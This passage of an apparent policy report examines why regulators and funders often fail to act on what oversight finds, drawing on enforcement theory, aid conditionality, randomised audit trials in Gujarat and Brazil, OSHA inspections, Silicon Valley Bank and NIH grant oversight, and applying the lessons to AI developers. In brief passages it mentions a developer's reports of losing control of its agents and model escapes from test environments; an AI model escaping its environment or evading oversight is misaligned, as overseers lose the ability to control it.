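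The pyramid helps explain why a powerful agency may do nothing when its only penalty is too severe for the offence. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a regulator whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. The public would not accept this for a minor offence, so the station can commit minor offences without punishment. The European Commission could face the same difficulty if it could respond to a late report only by withdrawing a widely used model from the market, which is why its milder powers matter. SB 53 has the opposite gap, because a large developer that pays $1 million and carries on faces no stronger penalty under that law. When California sought court-ordered changes at OpenAI in November 2026, it also sued the company as a public nuisance.

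A common objection to the pyramid is that a threat loses force if nobody ever carries it out. Braithwaite and colleagues sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced their rules and found a group with enormous powers, including the central bank and the broadcasting regulator, that almost never used them. Firms may have feared these powers enough that the agencies rarely needed to use them, or the agencies may have been tolerating breaches. The study did not measure how well each agency achieved its goals, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

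Ayres and Braithwaite accept much of the objection. They cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience of US price controls in the Second World War that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. If that is roughly right, an overseer that ignores a few flagrant breaches risks losing the compliance of the 75% as well. Ayres and Braithwaite also warn that an agency with great but unused powers may suffer a legal defeat or a political retreat the first time it tries to use them. Officials who fear this have a reason to wait, which leaves the powers untested.

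Keeping the threat of penalties credible also costs an agency most with the firms that offend most often. Shimshack and Ward (2019) point out that a regulator can deter firms that seldom offend with few penalties, but must punish frequent violators often to keep the same threat credible. An agency short of money may therefore be tempted to go easy on the worst offenders. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend escalating patiently against one persistent offender, with plenty of warning, and publicising the result so that other firms learn from it.

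### Money already promised

A funder that knows of a problem can withhold money, but it may gain little by doing so. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, studied donors who promise aid to a poor country on condition that its government carries out reforms. Most donor organisations first allocate money to a country and later decide whether to pay it out. By the time the donor learns that the government has not reformed, the donor has no other use planned for the money. Withholding it would leave the budget unspent and anger the government.

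If donors behave this way, their payments should not depend on whether governments reform. Svensson examined data on about 200 structural adjustment programmes, which lend to governments in return for economic reforms, and found no correlation between the share of the promised money that donors paid out and the recipient's willingness to reform.

*The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) gives evidence on staff incentives at Sida, the Swedish aid agency. In interviews, only 2% of respondents said that promotions depended on how well a person's past projects had done. Many of Sida's country departments made as much as 40% of the year's payments in the last two months of the budget cycle. Officials who had to spend their budgets by a deadline had little reason to stop a payment over a bad report.

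Svensson called the evidence from the 200 programmes preliminary, and other evidence is more favourable to conditions. *Company interests and foreign aid policy* cites a finding that governments implemented 80% of the macroeconomic conditions in 170 International Monetary Fund programmes between 1992 and 1998. Some of those governments would probably have made the changes anyway, but the figure suggests that conditions sometimes work.

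Svensson proposes promising the money to a group of recipients. A funder that would normally promise $10 million to each of five recipients could instead promise $50 million to all five together and divide it later according to their performance. The funder would then have a reason to refuse one recipient, because the money could go to another that had done better. Comparing the recipients would also help the funder tell poor effort from bad luck, since a shock that hit all five would not change their ranking.

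Under this scheme, recipients could not plan around a fixed sum, and they might agree among themselves not to compete. Managers at the funder would lose discretion and might resist the change. Svensson suggests limiting these problems by putting only part of the money into the pool. The scheme needs several recipients whose work the funder can compare, so it would not help a funder that supports only one AI laboratory. It might be more useful to a compute authority, which can usually give one user's lost time on a shared machine to another.

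Other economists have looked for ways to make a single funder's threat credible. *Reputation Concerns in Aid Conditionality* (Berlinschi, 2007) models a donor whose country departments share one reputation. A department that pays a government that has not reformed damages this reputation, but considers only the harm to itself. If headquarters decides instead, it considers the harm to all departments and refuses to pay. *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness* (Candel-Sánchez, 2014) proposes payments to the donor country that depend on policy, to give it a financial reason to keep to its conditions.

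A researcher could test Svensson's explanation on a funder of AI work by comparing grants whose money the funder could redirect with grants whose money it could not. If the funder stops payments after bad findings more often in the first group, that would support the explanation. If it rarely stops payments in either group, the cause is probably something else.

### Dependence on the developer

An overseer may also hold back because it needs the developer's help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognise that they know little about AI and turn to the dominant technology companies for expertise. Those companies have an interest in the answer and can influence policymakers without bribing them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, observes that regulators find it hard not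 to defer to firms that know much more than they do.

An overseer may also depend on the company for information. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently determine which AI systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do or how staff use them, so they rely on what the company chooses to disclose. An overseer that publishes a harsh finding may therefore worry that the company will disclose less next time. A legal right to inspect reduces this worry but may not remove it, because firms can make themselves harder to inspect. In Heyes's model of pollution control, firms move towards less transparent equipment when inspections are more frequent, and towards equipment that is easier to check when inspections are more thorough.

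If an overseer fails to act because it depends on the developer, it will soften its findings after the developer objects, even when the developer has supplied no new evidence. It will also act more often when its evidence came from victims, employees or its own tests than in equally serious cases where the developer supplied the evidence. Changing a draft to correct a real error that the developer pointed out is not a sign of dependence.

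### Staff, courts and politics

Enforcement takes many hours of skilled work, so an agency with few staff must choose its cases. In Garvie and Keeler's model, a pollution regulator with limited resources usually concentrates them on the firms for which compliance is most expensive. An agency may therefore fail to act against one developer because its staff are busy with another. If staffing is the cause, cases will wait, the agency will drop the less serious ones first, and it will act more often after it hires more people, even if the law stays the same.

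Even a well-staffed agency may fear losing in court. Heyes quotes William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as saying that four out of five of his decisions ended up there. Larger penalties can increase the risk of losing, because a firm can reduce what it pays by hiring better lawyers as well as by cleaning up. In some of the models Heyes surveys, a higher fine leads firms to spend so much more on lawyers that pollution increases. Vague rules add to the risk in cases against AI developers. SB 53, for example, doesn't define "materially increased", so if California sued over that phrase, it could not be sure how a judge would read it.

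If an agency fails to act because it fears losing in court, it can be expected to enforce clear rules more often than vague ones. It will act on a missed deadline, which is easy to prove, but not on a more dangerous breach that depends on a disputed definition. It may also accept weak settlements shortly before a trial. Internal legal advice would be better evidence of this fear, but agencies rarely publish it.

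Political pressure can stop an agency from pursuing a case that it has the staff and legal grounds to win. Firestone (2019) notes that studies have found political influence on which firms environmental regulators inspect, but that these studies generally don't cover how regulators respond to violations. Pressure can also come through a third party. *Company interests and foreign aid policy* models a donor that pays aid even though the recipient has broken the conditions, because a company with business in the recipient country wants the aid paid. An AI developer's investors, customers and suppliers could put similar pressure on an overseer.

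The Reagan administration's record helps to separate the effects of politics on enforcement from those of staffing. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, EPA enforcement under the Clean Water Act had fallen by 1982 to 27% of its 1977 peak. After a public backlash, it was 30% above the 1977 level by 1984. The US workplace safety agency imposed no penalties above $100,000 in Reagan's first term and 57 in his second, despite severe staff cuts during his presidency. A shortage of staff cannot explain that increase. The large penalties don't show that enforcement was broad, though, and the agency may have inspected fewer workplaces while it pursued them.

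### The case for restraint

An overseer that does not punish may still be getting problems fixed, perhaps faster than a court would. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion should come first because it is cheap, and that a mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than in mines. Persuasion can also produce better information. Braithwaite watched mine safety directors and nursing directors take inspectors aside, show them problems that head office would not pay to fix, and ask them to insist on repairs. Friendly inspectors learned more than those who behaved like police.

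Punishment can also damage goodwill. Many of the managers Braithwaite interviewed cared about their patients or workers as well as profit, and some resented inspectors who assumed the worst of them. Ayres and Braithwaite add that regulators must rely more on persuasion in industries where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Frontier AI fits this description, because a rule written for one model may not suit the next.

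Heavy fines can discourage firms from reporting their own faults. Heyes describes a model in which a firm that reports a breach must also repair it. If the penalty for the breach is too high, firms stop reporting, and more faults go unrepaired. Suppose that developers would report and fix 60 of 100 faults under light penalties but only 20 under heavy ones. An overseer using heavy penalties would have to find 40 of the 80 hidden faults and get them fixed to do as well. The solution in the model is to penalise the fault lightly and its concealment heavily.

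California's complaint against OpenAI may soon test whether acting on a developer's disclosures discourages others from making them. The complaint cites OpenAI's own reports of losing control of its agents. OpenAI may have had little choice about disclosing this, given the attorney general's subpoena. But other developers could conclude that being open about such incidents is dangerous, especially as SB 53's penalty for failing to report one is so low.

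An agency can also overlook some breaches to win compliance elsewhere, as in Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing*. Heyes gives an example in which a firm must follow two rules, each costing 15, and the maximum penalty for breaking either is 10. If the agency punishes every breach, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the agency offers to ignore one breach as long as the firm follows the other rule, the firm accepts, because that costs it only 15. But a firm that can follow each rule for less than 10 would have followed both without the deal, and now follows only one. The bargain therefore works only if the agency offers it mainly to firms that would otherwise not comply at all.

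The case for cooperation is weaker when the overseer and the firm will not deal with each other again, because a firm that cares only about profit can then cheat without losing anything later. Frontier developers deal with the same overseers repeatedly, which favours cooperation, but they also release new models often. If a developer negotiates for six months over a fault in one model, it may replace that model before the talks end, and the new one may have the same fault. An overseer that chooses persuasion therefore needs to set a deadline for the repair, check the result and take a stronger measure if the developer has not fixed the fault. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether the overseer is holding back deliberately or neglecting the problem.

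## Does acting on inspections change behaviour in other regulated fields?

Researchers have tested several of these explanations in fields where a regulator oversees hundreds or thousands of similar sites. When a lottery decides which sites receive an inspection or a stricter auditor, any later difference between those sites and the rest is probably due to the oversight. Oversight changed behaviour in most of these studies, but the changes were often modest and came mainly where people had reason to expect that a finding would have bad consequences for them.

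### Auditors whom the factory does not pay

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (around $480 at the time), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The state's pollution regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factory owners sued unsuccessfully to have the scheme abolished because the regulator did not follow up on the reports.

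Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in two industrial regions. For two years, a randomly chosen half of the plants came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
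- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers sent engineers to repeat the auditors' readings at some of the comparison plants, which had kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that were not paying them, so the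 improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of this gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the plants with the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Many of the worst polluters seem to have taken corrective action that reduced their pollution but left it above the limit.

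How the regulator responded to high readings probably explains this pattern. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's electricity made up less than 10% of its responses to readings up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit. An honest report was therefore much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly above the limit. The threat was real, since about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once in the year before the trial.

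The trial has important limits. The four changes came as a package, so it is unclear how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. In each year about three plants in ten filed no audit, and among those that did file, the fall in pollution was smaller and statistically insignificant. Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest comparison plants avoided filing, which would hide some of the difference. They infer that plants cleaned up because they feared penalties, but did not observe this directly. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers who repeated the readings might have begun to collude with the auditors had it run longer.

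### Why more inspections did little

The same researchers ran a second trial with the same regulator, this time testing the regulator's own inspections. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a project summary from a research network that runs such trials, the trial covered 960 plants, 481 of which received extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator could not choose which plants received the extra inspections.

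Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that doubling the rate of inspection only slightly increased compliance. The summary accompanying the study's data, *Replication Data for: The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, adds that the regulator cited plants in the extra-inspection group for violations twice as often but was no more likely to penalise them. Judging the regulator by its number of findings would therefore have made the trial look like a success.

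The result arose because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own inspections did, not because the regulator was unwilling to punish. It often penalised extreme violators, and it followed up both kinds of inspection in the same way. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Most of the extra visits therefore went to plants that it had some reason to neglect.

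An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 10% of slight breaches and 70% of extreme ones lead to a severe penalty, which is close to the regulator's pattern in the audit trial. Two sets of 100 inspections each find 45 breaches:

| Invented scenario | Slight breaches | Extreme breaches | Expected severe penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants chosen at random | 40 | 5 | 7.5 |
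| Plants the regulator suspects | 20 | 25 | 19.5 |

Both sets contain the same number of findings, but the second leads to more than twice as many severe penalties. This also explains why accurate audits worked better than extra inspections. The regulator would punish the extreme pollution that false audit reports had been hiding, but not the smaller breaches that the extra inspections mostly uncovered.

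Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator assigns reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. They derived that figure from a model of the regulator's choices fitted to the trial's data, not from a direct comparison. They also concluded that the regulator's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

A later trial in Gujarat suggests that better monitoring may not be enough. All the plants in the trial installed continuous emissions monitors, but only half sent the readings to the regulator. 3ie (2020), which funds evaluations of development programmes, gives two possible reasons for a weak response. Having the monitors may have changed behaviour in both groups, hiding any difference between them. Alternatively, the plants may have ignored the fact that their readings were being sent because the regulator could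 not yet use them to punish anyone.

### Random audits of Brazilian municipalities

In 2003, Brazil's federal audit office began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors visits for one or two weeks, checks accounts and inspects building works. The office then publishes a report online and sends it to other authorities that can take action against the officials involved. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

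Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities on their second or later audit with municipalities on their first. Because a lottery chose which municipalities to audit, any difference in corruption should be an effect of the earlier audit. Corruption was about 8% lower in municipalities that had already had an audit, and the chance of later legal action there, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, was 20% higher.

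Mayors also seem to have learned from their neighbours. In places with local media, one additional audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%. Auditors found that officials had diverted 30% of the federal money examined. At that rate, an average municipality, which received 15 million reais a year from the federal government, would lose about 4.5 million. Including the effect on neighbours, Avis and colleagues estimate that the audits saved 567,135 reais per municipality per year, so almost 4 million would still go missing.

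Audits could reduce corruption because voters remove dishonest mayors, or because mayors fear losing the next election or being prosecuted. Avis and colleagues built a model to separate these effects and attributed 72% of the reduction to fear of legal punishment. The model also predicts that a 10% rise in the expected punishment would lower corruption by about 9.8%. These figures are less certain than the 8% estimate because they depend on assumptions about how mayors weigh risks. The researchers also tested whether mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better and found no support for this.

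Avis and colleagues found that the audits did not reduce ordinary mismanagement, as opposed to corruption. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied appointed officials in the same programme. The only short-run improvement they found was in management practices, and it lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities. They call this surprising, because Brazilian law allows severe sanctions against corrupt officials as well as politicians. The two studies disagree somewhat about management, but together they suggest that the audits changed the conduct of elected mayors more than that of their staff.

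Timing may also matter. Avis and colleagues cite a study of Puerto Rico, where audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but the reduction had faded by later rounds of audits. They point out that Brazilian politicians, unlike those in Puerto Rico, could not anticipate their audits. In another Brazilian trial, the audit office warned 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of purchasing processes with waste or corruption fell by about 20% before any of those audits took place.

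### Inspections and publicity at American workplaces

Random inspections worked in California, although the Gujarat trial might suggest that they are a waste of effort. From 1996 to 2006 the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The improvement lasted for at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

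The inspections did not visibly harm the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, although the estimate relies on an insurer's survey of executives about the indirect costs of an injury.

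The results may differ from Gujarat's because the Gujarat trial added visits to plants that the regulator mostly knew already, whereas the California study compared inspected workplaces with ones that the lottery had passed over. In the year before the audit trial, the Gujarat regulator had inspected nearly 80% of the plants that filed audits. A first visit may teach an employer about hazards that it would willingly fix, while a third or fourth would add little. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

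Levine acknowledges several limits. The sample contained only single-site firms with at least 10 employees, under one state agency. It excluded inspections that followed an accident or a complaint, which make up about half of those in the United States. The comparison also leaves out any effect that the threat of inspection had on workplaces that were never inspected. Three older studies, from 1979 and 1991, had found no link between inspections and injuries, but none was randomised.

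Levine and his colleagues measured injuries using workers' compensation claims, which inspections give employers no new reason to record differently. Employers must also keep a log of injuries, but inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so an inspection can make a workplace look more dangerous in the logs. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after OSHA, the federal safety agency, fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

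OSHA can also influence employers it never visits by publicising what it finds. In 2009 it began sending press releases to local newspapers about serious violations when penalties were at least $40,000 (Johnson 2022, slides). A workplace with penalties of $41,000 is probably much like one with penalties of $39,000, except that only the first appears in a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to measure how other employers responded. One press release improved their compliance as much as 210 additional inspections would have, and they also had fewer injuries. According to Duke University, where Johnson works, compliance improved by 73%.

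Employers seem to have acted because they feared a costly reaction from their workers. The effect may therefore be weaker where workers have little power or no newspaper prints the story, and the American Economic Association notes that both unions and local news outlets have declined. OSHA also issued the press releases only after it had inspected a workplace and imposed a large penalty, so the result does not show that publicity could replace fines.

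### Escalation and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

The US Environmental Protection Agency treats repeat offenders more harshly than first offenders. A plant that keeps violating air pollution rules faces high fines and can become a "high priority violator". This approach resembles Harrington's model, in which firms comply to stay out of a strictly policed group.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effect of this escalation using a model of when plants invest in cleaner equipment. They fitted the model to plant records, which cover 107,705 plants according to Figueiredo, in *Are dynamic fines effective in reducing the damage caused by pollution?* They then simulated an agency that did not escalate, and found that pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage at its existing level, the agency would have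 to raise fines by 519%.

This is the largest effect in these studies but also the least direct, because nobody observed the EPA giving up escalation. The accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the model describes plants' responses to fines. The method does allow costs to vary between plants, which answers part of Raymond's objection that Harrington had assumed identical firms.

Silicon Valley Bank shows what can happen when a regulator escalates too slowly. The Federal Reserve supervised the bank and issued formal findings that required it to fix its problems. The Federal Reserve's review counts 54 of these findings from 2019 onwards, 31 of which were still open at the end of 2022. The number of open findings was about three times that at similar banks, according to a newspaper summary, *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*. The summary also cites the Government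 Accountability Office, which found that the Federal Reserve began work on an enforcement action in August 2022. That work was unfinished when the bank closed on 10 March 2023.

The Federal Reserve published its review on 28 April 2023. In the cover letter, the Federal Reserve (2023) blames the failure first on the bank's managers and directors, who did not control basic financial risks, but adds that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". The review gives three reasons for this:

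- Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew larger and more complex.
- When they did identify weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them.
- A change in supervisory policy had reduced standards and impeded effective supervision.

The newspaper summary links the policy change to the tenure of Randal Quarles, a former head of supervision at the Federal Reserve. The third reason is the hardest to verify. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, called the conclusions about weakened supervision the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. The Federal Reserve was also judging its own work, and Michael Barr, who led the review, held the post that Quarles had held when the policy changed.

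The Federal Reserve's inspector general, who works independently of its supervisors, re-examined the case. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve OIG, September 2023) recommends, among other things, guidance telling supervisors to assess future risks as well as financial indicators. This suggests that supervisors had not given enough weight to risks that had not yet caused losses.

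This bank's failure shows that an overseer can find problems, record them and tell a firm to fix them for years without getting the most important ones fixed. Something similar happened at Signature Bank in New York, where, according to the newspaper summary, supervisors were slow with their reports and failed to get senior managers to fix the problems they had identified. The first case doesn't prove that an earlier order would have saved the bank. A single failure also can't show how often slow escalation leads to disaster, because investigators rarely look so closely at banks that survive with many open findings.

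### How far the results apply to AI developers

Auditors' conflicts of interest seem the most likely of these problems to recur in AI. Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market where the audited company hires them, although they caution that their measurements apply only to Gujarat. An AI overseer could copy most of their reform by assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Auditors of AI developers need time to learn a company's systems, so it would make sense to assign them for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits.

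Rewarding auditors for accuracy would be harder with AI models than in Gujarat, where a second engineer could measure the same chimney for the same pollutant and expect a similar reading. Two competent teams may get quite different results from the same AI model, because the result depends on how skilfully each team draws out the model's abilities. A large gap would therefore not prove that either team had been careless or dishonest. Assigning auditors at random also requires many auditors. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, and far fewer organisations can test a frontier model.

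The small number of developers is a more basic obstacle to learning what works. Suppose an overseer chose three of six frontier developers at random for strict inspection. There are 20 ways to choose them, so even if all three inspected developers turned out safer than the other three, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. Any less clear-cut result would be weaker evidence. Inspections would also affect the uninspected developers. Brazilian mayors reacted to audits in neighbouring municipalities, and six companies that watch one another closely would react at least as much, so the uninspected developers would not show what happens without inspections.

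That sensitivity could make publicity a useful tool against AI developers, even if it makes the effect hard to measure. Johnson found that employers feared their workers' reaction, and AI developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers who can leave for a rival. The American Economic Association quotes Johnson as mentioning Google workers among those who use social media to publicise their employers' bad practices. However, the OSHA press releases concerned breaches of settled safety rules, and staff at an AI developer may not agree that a disputed finding about a model reflects badly on their employer.

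AI products also change faster than anything in these studies. A factory can use waste water treatment equipment for years after installing it, and the safety gains at Californian workplaces lasted at least five years. A correction to an AI model may last only until the developer replaces that model. An overseer would therefore get more lasting results by correcting how a developer tests and releases its models than by correcting individual models.

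Finally, the most serious harms from AI are rare. Pollution is present every day and injuries at dangerous workplaces are common enough to count, so researchers could detect a fall of 9%. If AI developers caused two serious incidents a year on average, a 9% fall would mean one fewer incident about every five years. Even without any improvement, around 14% of years would pass without an incident if incidents occurred independently.

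If an overseer instead counted lesser events, such as escapes from a test environment that harm nobody, the counts would have the same weakness as the injury logs in American factories. Developers that expect inspections may look for such events more carefully and record more of them, so the total could rise while their models became safer. Levine and his colleagues were able to use compensation claims, which workers had their own reasons to file. AI has no comparable record, because an escape that harms nobody leaves no victim to file a claim.

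## Do grant-making bodies act on what their monitoring finds?

Funders seem well placed to correct the organisations they pay, because they can withhold money. The fullest evidence on how often they do so comes from the US federal government, where inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) check whether agencies follow up on problems. Most of this evidence concerns universities, charities, local governments and small companies. Much less is publicly documented about funders of AI organisations.

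### A funder's tools

A US federal agency can, in increasing order of severity, ask questions, attach special conditions to a grant, withhold payments, suspend or terminate the grant, recover misspent money and exclude the recipient from future awards (debarment). Questions have some force because the recipient must give the agency access to any records relevant to the grant, including those of organisations it shared the money with.

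The order is only approximate, since a large university would lose less by repaying a few thousand dollars than by having a grant suspended. Exclusion is clearly the most severe. It covers awards from the whole executive branch and typically lasts no more than three years, according to the *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), in which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) decided to exclude a research charity. An official can ask a question on suspicion alone, but the agency needs a documented case to exclude a recipient, because the recipient can contest the decision.

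### The single audit

Federal agencies fund too many organisations to inspect them all, so they rely heavily on a yearly check called the single audit. The Congressional Research Service's *Searching the Federal Audit Clearinghouse* (2025) describes the process. Any state, city, university or charity that spends at least $1 million of federal money in a year (until recently, $750,000) must have an auditor examine how it manages all its federal grants together. The recipient sends the audit report to a public database, the Federal Audit Clearinghouse. For each finding, it must also write a corrective action plan that names a person responsible, the planned action and an expected completion date. The agency that awarded the money then has six months to issue a management decision on whether the plan is good enough.

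Recipients of federal awards submitted about 40,000 single audits in the 2023 financial year. GAO's *Single Audits* (2024) examined earlier audits and found that recipients spent $6.97 trillion in direct federal awards from 2017 to 2021. Of this, $1.17 trillion, or 17%, was linked to severe findings that were repeated over several years. This money wasn't necessarily misspent, because a finding may concern weak financial controls over money that still reached the right people. GAO also identified 213 findings from 2015 or earlier that were still unresolved in 2021.

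These counts leave out some recipients. GAO noted that the clearinghouse could not identify organisations that should have submitted an audit but did not. HUD OIG (2026), the inspector general of the US housing department, reported in July 2026 that some of the audit packages it had reviewed were significantly late and some were incomplete or inaccurate. It cautioned against using these results to judge the quality of the department's other single audits.

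GAO made ten recommendations to fix the system, and the two agencies responsible agreed with all of them. By April 2026 they had carried out two. All six recommendations to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, remained open. One was for OMB to develop a strategy to spot findings that were severe or had gone unresolved for years. OMB told GAO in March 2025 that it had no progress to report, and had given no update by mid-February 2026. The other agency, which runs the clearinghouse, said that planned staff cuts would significantly affect its funding and timetable for improvements. Eight months after GAO's report, Congress passed a law that provides for regular government-wide reviews of audit quality, which OMB had not arranged since 2007.

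Agencies are supposed to make sure a recipient has completed its corrective actions before they give it more money. The Congressional Research Service describes a later GAO report that found several cases in which they did not. In some, auditors had identified the same material weakness (a flaw in financial controls serious enough that a large error could go unnoticed) at the same recipient for over a decade. The clearinghouse does not show officials whether a recipient has resolved past findings, which makes this mistake easier to make.

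Even when an agency approves a corrective action plan on time, it may not check that the recipient carries it out. GAO's *Single Audits*, a separate report on COVID-19 relief money for Native American tribes, found that the Treasury issued its decisions late and that neither it nor the Department of the Interior had procedures for properly monitoring whether tribes were following their plans.

### Late decisions at the National Institutes of Health

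The National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of HHS, is the US government's main funder of medical research and awards more than $30 billion in research grants a year. HHS OIG's *NIH Did Not Consistently Meet Federal Single Audit Requirements for Extramural Grants* (2023) examined the 87 single audits on which NIH had to issue a decision between September 2020 and August 2021 and found that NIH had missed the six-month deadline for more than half of them.

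| Type of recipient | Decisions due | Late | Average time past the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 54 | 40 (74%) | 368 days |
| Non-profit | 33 | 11 (33%) | 112 days |
| All | 87 | 51 (59%) | 313 days |

The final delays were longer than the table shows, because NIH had still not decided 23 of the for-profit cases when HHS OIG analysed them. Staff tracked for-profit recipients by hand in a spreadsheet and had left two audits off it. NIH eventually issued its decisions on those two audits 815 and 563 days late.

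NIH dealt with audits in the order they arrived, although HHS policy encouraged it to take the riskiest first. Of the 48 audits with at least one risk factor, such as a repeat finding, 27 (56%) received a late decision, almost the same rate as for all audits.

NIH may have lost its authority to act on some findings because of the delays. As under the grant rules described earlier, a recipient can treat a finding as closed if two years pass without a decision or any follow-up. Five for-profit recipients could already do this. Three other audits were within a week of the two-year limit when HHS OIG alerted NIH, which followed up in time.

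NIH also did not change the terms of any new or existing award in response to an audit finding during the review period. Three recipients together received more than $14 million while NIH's decisions on their audits were overdue. NIH may have seen no need for stricter terms because it thought most recipients' plans were adequate. But its grant officials were poorly placed to judge. They had no direct access to the system that tracked whether findings were resolved, and they relied on a list of high-risk recipients that nobody had updated since 2018. Poor record-keeping can therefore explain much of the inaction, even if NIH also faced the problem Svensson described, that it had no other planned use for money already promised.

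HHS OIG had already found late decisions at NIH in 2016. NIH took corrective action in July 2020 by changing its policy to require decisions within six months, but most of the decisions due over the following year or so were still late. By June 2023 HHS had begun to measure how often its agencies met the deadline, but it set a target of 50%, even though the regulation requires every decision to be on time.

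NIH knew even less about recipients abroad. The Washington Times (2023) quotes the inspector general's finding that NIH did not receive 81 of the 109 audit reports due from foreign recipients that got most of their HHS funding from NIH.

The single audit would be of limited use for overseeing AI developers. It checks a recipient's finances and compliance with grant terms, so it could detect overspending on salaries but would probably miss a dangerous model. The government-wide rules also do not cover for-profit companies. HHS has extended the requirement to companies that spend enough HHS money, but an AI company with a grant from another department may not need a single audit.

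### EcoHealth Alliance

The longest public record of a funder dealing with a single troubled recipient concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research charity. In 2014 NIH gave it a grant to study bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Some of the experiments combined parts of different viruses, so from 2016 NIH required EcoHealth to report any hybrid that grew more than ten times as well as the original strain. By 2018 the grant terms called for EcoHealth to notify NIH "immediately".

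Most of the dates come from HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) and HHS's exclusion decision. The date NIH renewed the grant comes from the Washington Examiner's *Biden NIH resumes funding group tied to Wuhan coronavirus lab*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of September 2019 | EcoHealth's progress report for the fifth year of the grant is due, but EcoHealth does not submit it |
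| 24 April 2020 | NIH terminates the grant while reviewing allegations about the Wuhan institute |
| 8 July 2020 | NIH reinstates the grant and immediately suspends it |
| 23 July 2021 | NIH tells EcoHealth that the report is late |
| 3 August 2021 | EcoHealth submits the report |
| 20 October 2021 | NIH writes to EcoHealth about an experiment in the report that may have passed the growth limit |
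| 5 November 2021 | NIH asks for the Wuhan institute's original laboratory notebooks, which it never receives |
| 6 January 2022 | NIH attaches special conditions to two newer EcoHealth grants |
| 19 August 2022 | NIH ends the Wuhan institute's share of the original grant |
| 25 January 2023 | HHS OIG publishes its audit of NIH and EcoHealth |
| 26 April 2023 | NIH renews the original grant in a reduced form |
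| 15 May 2024 | HHS suspends EcoHealth from federal funding and proposes to exclude it |
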